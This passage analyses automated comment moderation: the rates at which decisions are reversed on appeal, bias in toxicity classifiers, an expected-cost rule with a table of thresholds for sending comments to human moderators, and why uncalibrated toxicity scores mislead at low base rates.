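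Neither figure is an error rate, because people mostly dispute decisions they believe to be wrong. Both sets include decisions by human moderators, and the Commission's figure covers all kinds of content, not only abuse. But the platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions, which is a lot of mistakes by their own judgment, and the 70% is evidence that user reports don't reliably correct missed hate speech.

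Missed abuse can drive its targets out of a discussion, and some of it contains threats. Wrongful removal also silences people, often without a moderator having read their comment. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a critique of Ofcom's plans for automated detection, argues that software that sees little more than the post itself will always lack context, and that decisions based on so little information become arbitrary. Both mistakes can hurt the same groups. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective flagged too much harmless text by or about minorities and also missed hate directed at them. A stricter threshold would catch more of that hate but also flag more of the harmless text.

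A site can make its priorities explicit by giving each outcome a cost. Let $M$ be the cost of leaving up a toxic comment, $W$ the cost of removing a harmless one and $c$ the cost of a human review. If $p$ is the probability that a comment is toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of $pM$ and removing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$. Assuming that reviewers are always right, a review is the cheapest choice when

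$$\frac{c}{M}<p<1-\frac{c}{W}$$

| Cost of missed abuse | Cost of wrongful removal | Cost of review | Send to a moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10% to 90% |
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 10% to 97.5% |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 2.5% to 90% |
| 40 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% to 97.5% |

A site can raise the upper limit to reduce wrongful removals and lower the lower limit to miss less abuse. It can do both if it pays for more reviews. If there are too few moderators to review the cases in the middle, the software has to decide them, and reducing one kind of error then increases the other.

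Toxicity scores are not probabilities, unlike the limits in the table. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.9 from a classifier calibrated on half-toxic data would mean only about an 8% chance that the comment is toxic, so automatic removal at that score would usually be wrong. A site should therefore label a sample of comments from each range of scores before it lets the software remove anything. For mild insults, it may find no range in which automatic removal is justified. For explicit threats, which can do much more harm if left up, the software could reasonably hide a high-scoring comment at once if a moderator reviews it soon and the author can appeal.
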